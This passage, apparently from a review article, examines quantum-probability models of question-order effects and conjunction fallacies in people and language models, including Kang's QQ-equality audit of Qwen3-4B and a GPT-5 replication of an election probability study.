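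In the bridge example, a "yes" to A puts the state at 0 degrees. The answer to B then moves it to 30 degrees with probability 0.75 or to 120 degrees with probability 0.25. The probability of a second "yes" to A is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

The same figure applies to repeating a "no". More than a third of respondents should therefore reverse their opinion within three questions.

Larger subspaces do not solve the problem. Khrennikov and colleagues prove that if a person always repeats the first answer after the intervening question, and would still do so after any slight change in the starting state, the projectors for A and B must commute and so produce no order effect. The proof concerns pairs of questions that show both repeated answers and an order effect. They had no experiment showing that people behave this way and relied on what they considered obvious.

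Busemeyer, who co-wrote the paper, later ran the experiment with Wang. They gave 325 people 12 pairs of questions that had produced order effects in earlier research. Participants rated A, then B, then A again on scales from 0 to 100. Many ratings of A changed. For each participant, Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of the changes, which averaged about 10 points. It was below 3.5 points for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter. As their quantum model predicted, the two ratings of A were less correlated in pairs where A and B were less correlated.

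The results show that people do not always give the same rating twice, but the experiment encouraged them to reconsider. Between ratings they had to memorise numbers, and the second question about A asked what they thought "AT THIS MOMENT". Random noise in the ratings of A could also produce both results, since it would weaken their correlation with the ratings of B and with each other. Busemeyer and Wang note that the quantum model, unlike a model of random measurement error, predicts identical ratings when the question about A is repeated immediately, but their experiment did not include that condition.

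They also reply that reversals should be rare in a model with many dimensions. In their 99-dimensional model, opinions cross the midpoint in at most about 10% of cases. This is more believable than the plane's 37.5%, but the model still doesn't allow for a person who remembers the first answer and repeats it. In 2025 Busemeyer and colleagues still described memory for recent judgements as an important challenge for quantum models. The same challenge applies to models of chatbots, because the first answer normally stays in the prompt, where the chatbot can copy it.

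### Measurements with more freedom

In the standard model, one projector determines both the probability of an answer and the state that follows. Generalised measurements separate the two. A positive-operator-valued measure (POVM) assigns each answer an unsharp effect, as described earlier, and the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. A quantum instrument also specifies the state after each answer, which need not be a projection of the state before it.

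POVMs alone do not restore replicability. Khrennikov and colleagues show that if people always give the same answer when asked a question twice in a row, the POVM must consist of ordinary projectors, which brings back the original problem. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) solves it with instruments that allow more flexible state changes.

Their example has four basic states, one for each combination of answers to A and B. For the bridge, a "yes" to A always moves the state to "safe, not repaired", and a "no" moves it to "not safe, repaired". The instrument for B always moves the state to "not safe, repaired" after a "yes" and to "safe, not repaired" after a "no". Once someone has answered one question, all later answers to both questions are fixed, so repeated answers are stable. The order of the questions also matters. A respondent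 who starts in "safe, repaired" says "yes" to A and then "no" to B, but if asked B first, says "yes" to B and then "no" to A.

This proves that instruments can combine the two effects, but it is not a realistic model of the surveys. The second answer always contradicts the first, whereas only about 22% of respondents gave different answers about Clinton and Gore. The QQ equality holds trivially because disagreement has probability 1 in both orders. Ozawa and Khrennikov say that a larger and more complicated model could also account for the QQ equality.

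The example also departs from the original explanation of order effects, which relied on projectors that don't commute. The projectors for A and B do commute here, so the answers to the two questions have an ordinary joint distribution in the starting state. The order effect comes entirely from the way each answer changes the state. Classical probability can reproduce every prediction of the example with four possible pairs of opinions, a probability for each pair, and a rule for changing the pair after each answer.

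Instruments do not have to satisfy the QQ equality either. Suppose that question B always gets a "yes" and leaves the respondent certain to answer "yes" to A. If B comes first, the answers never disagree. If A comes first and gets a "yes" with probability 0.25, the answers disagree with probability 0.75. Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018) had already shown in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making* that POVMs can violate the equality. They add that widening the context of the questions can in principle turn such a model back into a standard one. But that brings part of the context into the model, and the equality need not hold for the original questions.

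Without further restrictions, instruments can fit any answer frequencies for two questions asked in both orders. A model can use one state for a respondent who has not answered anything and a separate state for each of the four possible first answers. In each of those four states, it can set the probabilities of the second answer to the observed frequencies. All five states can be perpendicular, which makes the model effectively classical.

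*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* emphasises that the QQ equality has no free parameter that could be adjusted after a failed prediction. This is true as long as the model uses projectors. A modeller who switches to instruments after a failure can choose an instrument that fits the data. Wang and Busemeyer criticise Bayesian models that add question order as an extra event, because such models only redescribe the findings after the fact. The same criticism applies to an instrument chosen to fit the answers it is supposed to explain.

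## Do language models' order effects follow the quantum prediction?

In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Pilsung Kang put 18 pairs of questions to a small language model in both orders. Kang found no earlier test of this kind. Thirteen pairs violated the QQ equality, which the standard quantum model predicts. The quantum model fails for this language model, but the violations do not establish what caused the order effects. The language model was nearly certain of most answers, and some results changed when Kang swapped the letters that stood for the answers. The five pairs that satisfied the equality are even weaker evidence, because a respondent who sometimes just repeats the first answer also satisfies it.

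### Both answers in both orders

A pollster has to give the two question orders to different people, because nobody can forget the first interview. A language model starts each conversation afresh, and an experimenter can read its answer probabilities directly. Kang's protocol has four steps:

1. Ask question A and read the probabilities of the two permitted answers, rescaled to add up to 1.
2. Add "yes" to the conversation as the model's own reply, ask question B, and read the probabilities again. Then do the same with "no" as the reply to A.
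3. Multiply the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that follow it.
4. Repeat everything with B first.

For example, if the model answers "yes" to A with probability 0.8 and then "no" to B with probability 0.25, the sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The calculation covers all four sequences because the second step makes the model continue from each first answer, even one it would rarely give. Kang then took the probability that the two answers differ when A comes first and subtracted the same probability when B comes first. The result, q, is zero if the QQ equality holds. Kang counted a pair as satisfying the equality if q was within 0.02 of zero.

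The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has four billion parameters and answered without reasoning. Ten of the pairs came from classic surveys, including the Clinton-Gore poll. Three were copies with the names changed, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorised the original results. The other five were new, such as one asking whether each of two job candidates should get an interview.

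The new pairs used the answers "yes" and "no". The other 13 pairs used a letter for each option, with a key in every message. Kang ran these 13 pairs twice, swapping the letters the second time, and averaged the results.

The readings seem sound. Words other than the two permitted answers had a combined probability of at most about two in ten million, and the frequencies in sampled conversations matched the calculated ones for the pairs Kang checked.

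### Thirteen failures and five passes

The table shows q for four of the pairs. For the last column, the model was instructed to answer as an average American adult would have in the survey year.

| Question pair | First lettering | Letters swapped | Average | As an average American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | −0.56 | +0.92 | +0.18 | −0.57 |
| Are Blair and Brown honest? | +0.36 | 0.00 | +0.18 | −1.00 |
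| Do few or many white people dislike black people, and the reverse? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

In the Gallup poll, q was −0.003 for Clinton and Gore. For the language model, q was large with both letterings but had opposite signs, so the average of +0.18 describes neither. Of the 13 lettered pairs, four failed with both letterings, five passed with both, and four passed with only one. All five new pairs failed.

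Three of the five passes are trivial because the order of the questions made almost no difference. The fourth, the pair about racial dislike, had a large order effect with one lettering and almost none with the other. Only the fifth, which Kang labels s1-07, had a clear order effect under both letterings and a q of zero.

The instruction to answer as an average American applied to eight of the pairs. Six of them failed, compared with four of the same eight under the plain instruction. One pair's q went from −0.01 to −1.00, the most extreme value possible, which means the model was practically certain to give matching answers in one order and different answers in the other. Kang also tested the pairs for contextuality and certified none as contextual.

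### A pass that rules out the quantum model

These are the averaged results for s1-07.

| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.387 | 0.000 |
| A yes, B no | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A no, B yes | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No to both | 0.613 | 1.000 |

The probability of a "yes" to A falls from 0.387 to zero when A comes second, and the probability of a "yes" to B rises from zero to 0.387. The answers never differ in either order, so q is zero. Kang explains how this is possible by writing the probability of different answers as

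P(A yes) + P(B yes) − 2P(yes to both).

With A first, this is 0.387 + 0.387 − 0.774 = 0, and with B first, every term is zero. The marginals change a lot between the two orders, but the change in the probability of two yeses exactly compensates.

Kang concludes that s1-07 is consistent with the QQ equality, but that this does not show that a quantum model can produce the whole table. The standard quantum model cannot, because in it an answer that was already certain leaves the state unchanged. When B comes first, the language model is certain to answer "no" to B and then "no" to A, so its state must already lie in both "no" subspaces. It would then have to answer "no" to both questions when A comes first, too. Rounding in the table allows for a few per cent of "yes" answers to A in that order, but not the 39% reported.

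A simple classical rule reproduces the table exactly. Under this rule, the model answers the first question with its usual probabilities, 0.387 for "yes" to A and zero for "yes" to B, and then copies that answer to the second question. The table does not show whether it copies the letter or the opinion, because each letter stood for the same answer throughout the conversation.

### Repeating the first answer

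Kang proves that a less extreme version of this rule always satisfies the QQ equality. Let u be the probability of a "yes" to A when A comes first, and v the probability of a "yes" to B when B comes first. The respondent repeats the first answer with probability r, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. The two answers can differ only if the respondent does not repeat, so when A comes first,

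P(A yes, then B no) = u(1 − r)(1 − v),

P(A no, then B yes) = (1 − u)(1 − r)v.

The total probability of different answers is

(1 − r)[u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v].

The expression is symmetric in u and v, so the total is the same when B comes first. The order still matters, though. For example, when B comes second, the probability of a "yes" to B changes from v to ru + (1 − r)v, which is closer to u. This doesn't require quantum probability, since each respondent could have a fixed opinion on each question and toss a coin to decide whether to repeat their first answer.

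In the Clinton-Gore poll, 53.5% of those who gave a yes-or-no answer said "yes" to Clinton when he came first, and 76.2% said "yes" to Gore when he came first. If each person's two answers were independent, they would differ 48% of the time. They differed only 22% of the time, which requires an r of about 0.54. With that value, the rule predicts that 66% will say "yes" to Clinton and 64% to Gore when each comes second. The observed figures were 59% and 67%, so the rule correctly predicts a rise for Clinton and a fall for Gore but overestimates both changes.

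Using the percentages for all respondents makes the fit look better, but it mixes two groups, because the 22% excludes people who did not answer "yes" or "no" to both questions. The first-position percentages for all respondents were 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore. With these, an r of 0.56 gives second-position figures of 60% for Clinton and 58% for Gore, while the observed figures were 57% and 60%.

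The model fits poorly partly because it treats all respondents as alike. People who trusted Clinton were probably more likely to trust Gore anyway, which makes their answers match without any repetition. If the model allows for this, an r of about one-third is enough to fit the poll within sampling error. It then predicts 61% for Clinton and 69% for Gore in second position. The QQ equality still holds after this change, because Kang also proves that if each respondent satisfies it, a mixture of them does too, as long as the mixture is the same for both question orders.

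The repetition rule makes the testable prediction that one question must lose whatever the other gains by coming second. Other Gallup polls that Wang and Busemeyer analysed do not fit this pattern. When interviewers asked how many white people disliked black people and how many black people disliked white people, each question drew a larger share of "many" or "all" answers when it came second, rising from 42% to 54% and from 46% to 56%. In a poll about the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between the two men's ratings widened, whereas repetition would have narrowed it.

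Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested the simple repetition rule more widely on their human data. Under this rule, order effects should be proportional to the difference between the two first-position figures, but the correlation was only 0.04. Repetition is therefore not a general explanation of order effects in people.

*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* proposes a class of repetition models as an alternative to the quantum model, and finds that they account for the same data about as well overall. It also warns that analysing pooled answers as if all respondents were alike can lead researchers to wrongly reject some classical models. The Clinton-Gore calculation shows how this can happen.

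### What a pass or a failure establishes

Some forms of repetition violate the QQ equality. If a respondent repeats "yes" with probability r₁ and "no" with probability r₂ in both orders, Kang's formula gives

q = (r₂ − r₁)(u − v).

With the Clinton-Gore figures and invented values of 0.6 for r₁ and 0.4 for r₂, q is about 0.045, which Kang would count as a failure. Repetition can also be stronger in one order than in the other, which makes q nonzero unless the respondent's independent answers would never differ.

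A pass is therefore compatible with both the standard quantum model and symmetric repetition. A failure rules out both, but not quantum instruments or classical models with unequal repetition. Kang did not try to fit the unequal-repetition models to the 13 failures, so what caused the failures remains unknown.

A defender of the standard quantum model could reply that something other than the first answer changed the context, as Wang and Busemeyer argued about the baseball poll. With a language model, the wording of the first question also stays in the prompt and may affect the second answer directly. But survey respondents hear the first question too, so this defence would also weaken the case for applying the model to people.

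### When nearly every answer is certain

Kang called a pair saturated if more than half of its readings gave one answer a probability above 0.99. By this standard, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated, and all 18 were with a threshold of 0.95. The instruction to answer as an average American hardly reduced saturation, since seven of the eight pairs were still saturated. It may even have encouraged uniform answers, because an average American has one typical opinion rather than the range found in a random sample of Americans.

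Saturation makes the test easy to pass. If every answer is certain, the two answers either always differ or never differ in a given order, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1, and half of the possible combinations pass with q = 0. The close match in the Gallup poll is much more impressive, because the rate of differing answers could have taken any value between 0 and 1.

Saturation does less to weaken the failures as evidence against the quantum model. By the argument used for s1-07, a respondent who is certain of both answers should show no order effect under the standard quantum model, so certain answers that reverse with the order count against it. But we can learn little from them about what causes the reversal, because many different mechanisms can produce the same few extreme patterns.

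Other studies also find that chat models often give the same answer when a question is repeated. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer opinion questions as people with particular demographic profiles, with 50 runs for each combination of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found identical answers in all 33 runs for 82.7% of its combinations of question and model.

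The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems largely responsible. Jang and colleagues asked models to choose answers at random in stated proportions, such as 70% and 30%. In all three model families they compared, the assistant version missed the target proportions by more than the original model did. In the one family whose intermediate versions they could test, the error grew at every stage of this training. In an example from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), an untuned model asked to pick a number up to 30 gave its most likely choice, 17, a probability of 0.178, while the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993.

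The effect of the letters is harder to generalise. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found no effect from changing which letter stood for which verdict, although the order of the options shifted GPT-5 mini's yes-no answers by up to 23 percentage points. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average response by about a fifth of the scale, so the researchers reversed it in half of the runs. Such averaging removes a bias from the overall result, but the separate results are also needed because in Kang's Clinton-Gore pair it hid two large failures with opposite signs.

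### Larger models and a third question

Kang tested one small model with forced one-word answers, and no one appears to have published a QQ test on a larger model. The closest later experiment is Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Kang's. Armstrong set the model's first answer to "yes" or "no" and measured the effect on a second question about the same subject, for example "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess a game?". The two conversations differed by a single token, so the wording of the first question could not explain the difference in the second answers.

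The first answer influenced the second in all 22 models, but not always by making the model repeat it. In Kang's model, changing only the opening instructions reversed how the model internally used the first answer, so a single repetition rate is unlikely to describe this model under all instructions.

Armstrong did not test the QQ equality, and reported changes in log-odds rather than the probabilities that the equality requires. A fall from 99.9% to 99% is a large change in log-odds but less than one percentage point in probability. However, the experiment covered both orders of 1,800 question pairs and recorded the models' answers to each question on its own, which should provide most of the data needed to test the equality.

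Asking questions in the order A, B, A would be more revealing, but no one seems to have published such an experiment on a language model either. In the plane version of the quantum model, the answer to B erases the effect of the first answer to A, so the final answer should depend only on the answer to B. An experimenter could test this with Kang's method by committing "yes" or "no" as the first answer to A, keeping the answer to B the same, and checking whether the probabilities of the final answer differ.

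Language models will probably repeat their first answer, since it is still in the prompt. That alone would rule out only the plane version of the quantum model. If a model always repeated its first answer and also showed robust order effects, the proof by Khrennikov and colleagues would rule out every version of the standard quantum model, though not quantum instruments.

### Restoring varied answers

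Raising the temperature is not a promising way to make answers less certain. Jang and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would sometimes need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70-30 split, but the maximum setting is 2. Rescaling the probabilities also changes q, so the result would depend on the temperature the experimenter chose.

Chat models match human surveys much more closely when asked to estimate the percentages. For GPT-4o, this cut the error from 0.46 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. But the estimates reflect what the model has learned about people, and its training data may have included the Gallup results. They do not measure how the model's own first answer affects its second.

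Kang suggests combining many personas or models, in the same proportions for both orders, to imitate a varied population. This would produce varied totals, but each persona might still give each answer with certainty. The standard quantum model predicts no order effect for such a persona, and therefore none for a group of such personas. Failures with opposite signs could also cancel in the total, so Kang recommends reporting the results for each persona or model separately.

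A fair test needs a model whose own answers to a question vary. Base models, which have had no assistant training, are good candidates, and *SimBench* (2025) found that they matched human answers best on questions that divide people. Fine-tuning on survey data is another option. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), it raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human figure of 0.10. The distributions of answers still differed significantly from the human ones on almost every question, but a QQ test does not require a model to match people.

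An experimenter could screen new questions for those where the first answer has a probability between, say, 0.2 and 0.8, whichever way the options are lettered. The second answers would need the same check, because committing to the first answer may remove the uncertainty. Even if the answers satisfied the QQ equality, repetition could still explain the result, so the experiment should include pairs where each question is more likely to get a "yes" when it is asked second. The standard quantum model can produce that pattern, but symmetric repetition cannot.

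## Do quantum models explain heuristic probability judgements?

People often judge "A and B" more probable than A, an error called the conjunction fallacy, which no joint distribution allows. The standard quantum model permits this error because it evaluates A and B one after the other. It accounts for some of people's errors but forbids others that they commonly make. OpenAI's GPT-5 makes almost only the errors that the model permits, but slightly unstable classical probabilities could produce the same errors, so they do not clearly support a quantum account. GPT-5's answers also add up in a way that the simplest quantum model rules out.

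### Linda and the likelier event

In the best-known example, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, a heuristic that judges probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a typical feminist, so mentioning feminism makes the description seem more likely.

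The disjunction fallacy is the corresponding error with "or", in which people judge "A or B" less probable than A alone or B alone. *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors* (Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, 2011) discusses an experiment in which participants made both errors. On average, they gave "feminist" a probability of 0.83, "feminist or bank teller" 0.60, "feminist and bank teller" 0.36 and "bank teller" 0.26. Under classical probability, the "or" statement must have a probability of at least 0.83 and the "and" statement at most 0.26.

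Busemeyer and colleagues explain both errors with the projection rules described earlier and the assumption that people consider the likelier event first. Few people have thought about feminism and bank telling together, so they consider the two questions one at a time. Concluding that Linda is a feminist moves the state onto the "feminist" subspace and removes some of the details that made her an implausible bank teller. It is easier to imagine a feminist working in a bank than to imagine Linda working there.

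The bridge example gives the same pattern. With the state at 60 degrees, A (safe) has probability 0.25 and B (repaired) has 0.75. B is likelier, so it comes first:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B) = 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

This is above A's probability of 0.25 but below B's 0.75, so the model produces a single fallacy. It cannot produce a double fallacy, because it multiplies the probability of the likelier event by a number no greater than 1.

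For "A or B", the model calculates the probability that both are false and subtracts it from 1. It evaluates not-A first because not-A (0.75) is more likely than not-B (0.25), and the result is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375. This is a single disjunction fallacy because the result is above the probability of A (0.25) but below that of B (0.75), and "A or B" cannot be less likely than B.

This explanation depends on the assumed order. If A came first, "A and B" would have a probability of only 0.1875, and there would be no fallacy. Busemeyer and colleagues argue that the likelier event fits the story better and so comes to mind sooner. From the order assumption, they also predict that someone who has just judged the unlikely event should start from that event, which should shrink the fallacy. In an experiment they cite, the conjunction averaged 0.26 and the unlikely event 0.18 when participants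 judged the conjunction first. When they judged it last, the averages were 0.17 and 0.14, which did not differ significantly. The result fits the prediction, but the fallacy may also shrink because people notice a conflict more easily when they have just given the smaller number.

### GPT-5's errors

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) uses GPT-5 to repeat an experiment that Pothos and other psychologists ran on Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant judged 78 probabilities, such as the probability that Donald Trump would win Ohio, or that he would win Ohio and Joe Biden would win Michigan. The researchers gave GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of 553 of the original participants, one participant at a time, and collected 43,134 judgements. For each question, GPT-5 could see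 its instructions and its seven most recent answers.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Double fallacies, as a share of these | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Disjunctions with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Double fallacies, as a share of these | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error in P(A) + P(not-A) | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the total of the four conjunctions | 1.250 | 0.001 |
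| Correlation between conjunction and disjunction fallacies | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The two "average error" rows measure complementarity, the requirement that the probabilities of an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. "Trump wins Ohio" and "Biden wins Ohio" form one such set. For two states, the set contains the four possible combinations of winners.

Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's reasoning resembles a quantum model without noise. The 2011 model allows single fallacies, forbids double ones and satisfies complementarity. It also links the two kinds of fallacy, and the correlation of 0.97 seems to confirm this link. Imannezhad and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation might instead result from GPT-5's low error rates.

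Demographic details had no robust effect on the fallacies, so the 553 personas were close to repeated runs of the same respondent. Each persona was asked about one of two sets of three states, and the set it received strongly affected both kinds of fallacy. Some of the correlation could reflect the difference between the two sets.

GPT-5 also knew who had won in 2020, and this hindsight could have reduced its errors. To test this, the researchers gave 100 personas the same task about the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates. The fallacy rates fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, so hindsight does not explain the low rates.

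### Averaging and the total of four conjunctions

Suppose a respondent judges "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B, which gives 0.5 in the bridge example. The average exceeds the smaller probability but not the larger, so averaging produces single fallacies and no double ones, just like the quantum model. If the respondent uses the same average for "A or B", the disjunction falls below the larger probability by exactly as much as the conjunction exceeds the smaller, so the two fallacies are perfectly correlated.

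Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that averaging also rules out double fallacies, and suggested ways to tell the two models apart, such as asking people how probable "A and not-A" is. The quantum model gives a probability of zero, while averaging gives a value between the probabilities of A and not-A. In people, the fallacies shrink a great deal when the two events are mutually exclusive. In another experiment, people judged "A and X" more probable than "B and X", but "A and Y" less probable than "B and Y". Simple averaging can't produce this pattern, because swapping X for Y should not change whether A or B contributes more. The pattern is consistent with classical probability, since A may be likelier given X and B likelier given Y. These results are evidence against averaging in people, but they don't favour quantum probability.

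The correlation of 0.97 doesn't require either model. By De Morgan's law, "A or B" is false exactly when A and B are both false, so

P(A or B) = 1 − P(not-A and not-B).

If a respondent follows this rule and also makes P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1, P(A or B) falls below P(A) by exactly as much as P(not-A and not-B) exceeds P(not-A). Each disjunction fallacy is then paired with a conjunction fallacy of the same size. The experiment included all four conjunctions and all four disjunctions for each pair of states, so such a respondent would show a correlation of 1. GPT-5's nearly identical rates for the two fallacies, 18.8% and 18.7%, fit this explanation.

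The total of the four conjunctions is more informative. Averaging gives a total of 2, as in the earlier data on fruits and vegetables. In the bridge example, the quantum model with the likelier event first gives

0.5625 + 0.0625 + 0.1875 + 0.5625 = 1.375.

The excess over 1 is a consequence of the fallacy. Let A be the least probable of the four events A, not-A, B and not-B, which makes not-A the most probable. The order rule puts not-A first in both of its conjunctions, so those two add up to P(not-A). It puts A second in both of its conjunctions. The total is therefore

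1 + P(B, then A) + P(not-B, then A) − P(A).

If the probability of "A and B" exceeds that of A, the total must exceed 1 by at least the difference. In the plane, the same holds for a fallacy in any of the four conjunctions.

GPT-5's totals differed from 1 by only 0.001 on average, so at most about 11% of them can have been wrong by 0.01 or more. Because GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, every fallacy was at least 0.01 in size. If the plane model were right, fallacies could occur only in sets whose totals were wrong by at least that much, and so in no more than about 11% of conjunctions. The study found them in 18.8%, which rules out the plane model. A version with larger subspaces could fit these figures only if most of the fallacies were in conjunctions that did not include the least probable event.

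Classical probabilities that drift slightly during the conversation would explain the figures more easily. Suppose GPT-5 first gives Trump a 68% chance in Ohio and a 91% chance in Missouri. Later, when asked about combinations, it gives these (invented) answers:

| | Trump wins Missouri | Biden wins Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| Trump wins Ohio | 69% | 1% |
| Biden wins Ohio | 22% | 8% |

The four answers add up to 100% and form an ordinary joint distribution, but they imply a 70% chance that Trump wins Ohio, up from 68% earlier. The 69% chance that he wins both states exceeds the earlier figure for Ohio, which is a conjunction fallacy. Biden's chance of winning at least one state is 31%, below his earlier 32% in Ohio, which is a disjunction fallacy. Neither is a double fallacy, because a two-point drift is far too small to lift the conjunction above the 91% for Trump in the other state.

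The experiment's design allowed GPT-5's estimates to drift. The six questions about single states came first, so when asked about Biden in Ohio, GPT-5 could still see its answer about Trump there and only had to subtract it from 100. It could no longer see those first answers by the time it answered most of the combined questions. The experiment did not vary how far back GPT-5 could see. Asking the single-state questions again at the end would test whether drift explains the fallacy. If GPT-5 then gave Trump 70% in Ohio, the fallacy would disappear.

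### Noise, small samples and double fallacies

The 2011 model has a different problem when applied to people, who often commit double fallacies. In the election experiment, double fallacies made up more than a third of people's conjunction fallacies, whereas Busemeyer and colleagues had described them as infrequent and thought random error could explain them.

Some rival theories keep classical probability and add errors in how people read it off from memory. Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, ran four experiments that compared the quantum model with one of these theories, "probability theory plus noise". In a simple version, a person recalls past cases, counts those in which the event occurred, and misreads each case with probability d. An event with true probability P then receives an average judgement of

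P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = d + (1 − 2d)P.

This moves every judgement towards one-half, and moves it further when d is larger. Suppose A has probability 0.10, B has 0.12 and "A and B" has 0.08, which is consistent. If d is 0.10 for a single event and 0.15 for the more complicated conjunction, the average judgements are 0.18, 0.196 and 0.206. The conjunction is now judged more probable than either of its parts, which is a double fallacy.

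The Bayesian sampler, another classical theory, produces similar results differently. In this theory, people imagine a small number of cases and shift their estimate towards one-half because the sample is small. They imagine fewer cases for a conjunction than for a single event, so they shift their estimate for the conjunction further.

Noise of the first kind raises the average total of the four conjunctions to 1 + 2d. GPT-5's totals are consistent with almost none of this noise, since an average excess of 0.001 would mean a d of only 0.0005. People's totals missed 1 by an average of 1.25, which is more than misreading alone can explain. Misreading can raise the average total by at most 1, which happens when d is one-half and the judgements no longer depend on the true probabilities. Scatter in individual answers could account for some of the remaining error.

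The psychologists who ran the original election experiment, among them Busemeyer and Pothos, proposed the quantum sequential sampler. It draws repeated samples from a quantum state and replaces projectors with the unsharp effects described earlier. It can produce double fallacies and violations of complementarity, and it predicted the judgements of their 1,451 participants better than the Bayesian sampler in several tests of generalisation. These results support it as a description of people. But the 2011 model ruled out double fallacies, which was one of its clearest predictions, and the newer model gives that prediction up. Imannezhad and colleagues match the newer model to people and the older one to GPT-5. Between them, the two versions allow a quantum model to fit whether or not a respondent commits double fallacies.

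### The order effect behind the fallacy

The quantum model of Linda can produce a conjunction fallacy only if it also predicts an order effect when A and B are asked as separate yes-no questions. If the probability of "yes" to B and then "yes" to A is 20 percentage points higher than the probability of "yes" to A alone, asking B first must raise the frequency of "yes" to A by at least 20 points, because that frequency also includes people who answer "no" to B and then "yes" to A.

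In *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018) tested this on French students. The students read a short description and then answered two questions, such as whether Linda is a feminist and whether she is a bank teller, in one order or the other. The seven tasks were based on four stories and had 302 to 496 students each.

In two of the tasks, any order effect was smaller than 10 percentage points. Participants in one judged whether a randomly chosen Frenchman was over 55 and whether he had had a heart attack. Those in the other judged whether a Russian woman lived in New York and whether she was an interpreter. One version of the Linda task had a clear order effect but violated the QQ equality, because 55% of students gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 35% did in the other. The reciprocity equations,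 which apply only to models that represent each answer by a single line, failed in all seven tasks. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues conclude that the quantum explanation fails in at least three of the seven.

This is a serious objection to a theory that aims to explain the conjunction fallacy in general. It is less decisive for the two tasks without a large order effect, because the researchers did not measure the fallacy in the same students. They relied on earlier experiments to show that these stories produce it. If the fallacy in these students was smaller than 10 points, it would be compatible with the order effects that the study could not rule out. The heart-attack story showed an order effect when students answered on paper.

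Busemeyer and colleagues could reply that answering "yes" aloud commits a person more firmly than considering a question privately. Their model would then need different rules for spoken and silent answers, and its success with opinion polls would no longer support its explanation of the Linda problem.

### Where the interference term comes from

In classical probability, the probability that the bridge is safe, P(A), is the probability that it is repaired and safe plus the probability that it is unrepaired and safe. Quantum probability adds a third term to this law of total probability.

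Start with the state vector and split it into its B-yes and B-no projections. Projecting both onto A gives two new arrows, and their sum is the state's own projection onto A. The squared length of the first arrow is p = P(B yes, then A yes), and that of the second is q = P(B no, then A yes). By the usual rule for adding arrows, if the angle between them is φ, the squared length of their sum is

P(A) = p + q + 2√(pq) cos φ.

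Researchers call φ the phase and the last term interference. In the bridge example, p is 0.5625 and q is 0.0625. The arrows have lengths 0.75 and 0.25 and point in opposite directions, so cos φ is −1 and the interference is −0.375. Adding the three terms gives 0.25, the probability of A when it comes first. The conjunction fallacy occurs whenever the interference is negative and larger in magnitude than q, because P(A) is then less than p.

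The phase explains very little if a modeller can choose it after seeing the answer. If a respondent had given A a probability of 0.40 with the same p and q, cos φ would be −0.6 and the phase about 127 degrees. For any answer from 0.25 to 1, the modeller could find a phase that fits, because the interference term can take any value between −2√(pq) and +2√(pq). If p and q are both 0.25, the formula can fit every probability from 0 to 1. A modeller who picks a new phase for each item has as many free parameters as observations.

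The same problem affects a famous application of interference, the disjunction effect, which is different from the disjunction fallacy. In an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, participants defected 97% of the time when told that their opponent had defected, 84% when told that the opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when told nothing. If each uninformed participant had acted as though told one move or the other, their defection rate should have been between 84% and 97%. A quantum model can account for the lower rate with interference, using a phase of about 108 degrees if participants considered both moves equally likely.

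Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, point out that the classical calculation treats every uninformed participant as certain of the opponent's move. They add a group that is unsure. For example, if 10% feel certain that the opponent will defect, 10% feel certain of cooperation, and the remaining 80% are unsure and defect 56% of the time, the overall defection rate is 63%, which is consistent with classical probability.

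They prove that a classical model with three such groups can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1. This removes the argument that the experiment requires quantum probability, but it also means their own model would have fit any such results. The experiment did not measure how sure the participants were, so to test the model, a researcher would have to ask them and check whether the unsure ones defect less.

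### The law of total probability in seven recent models

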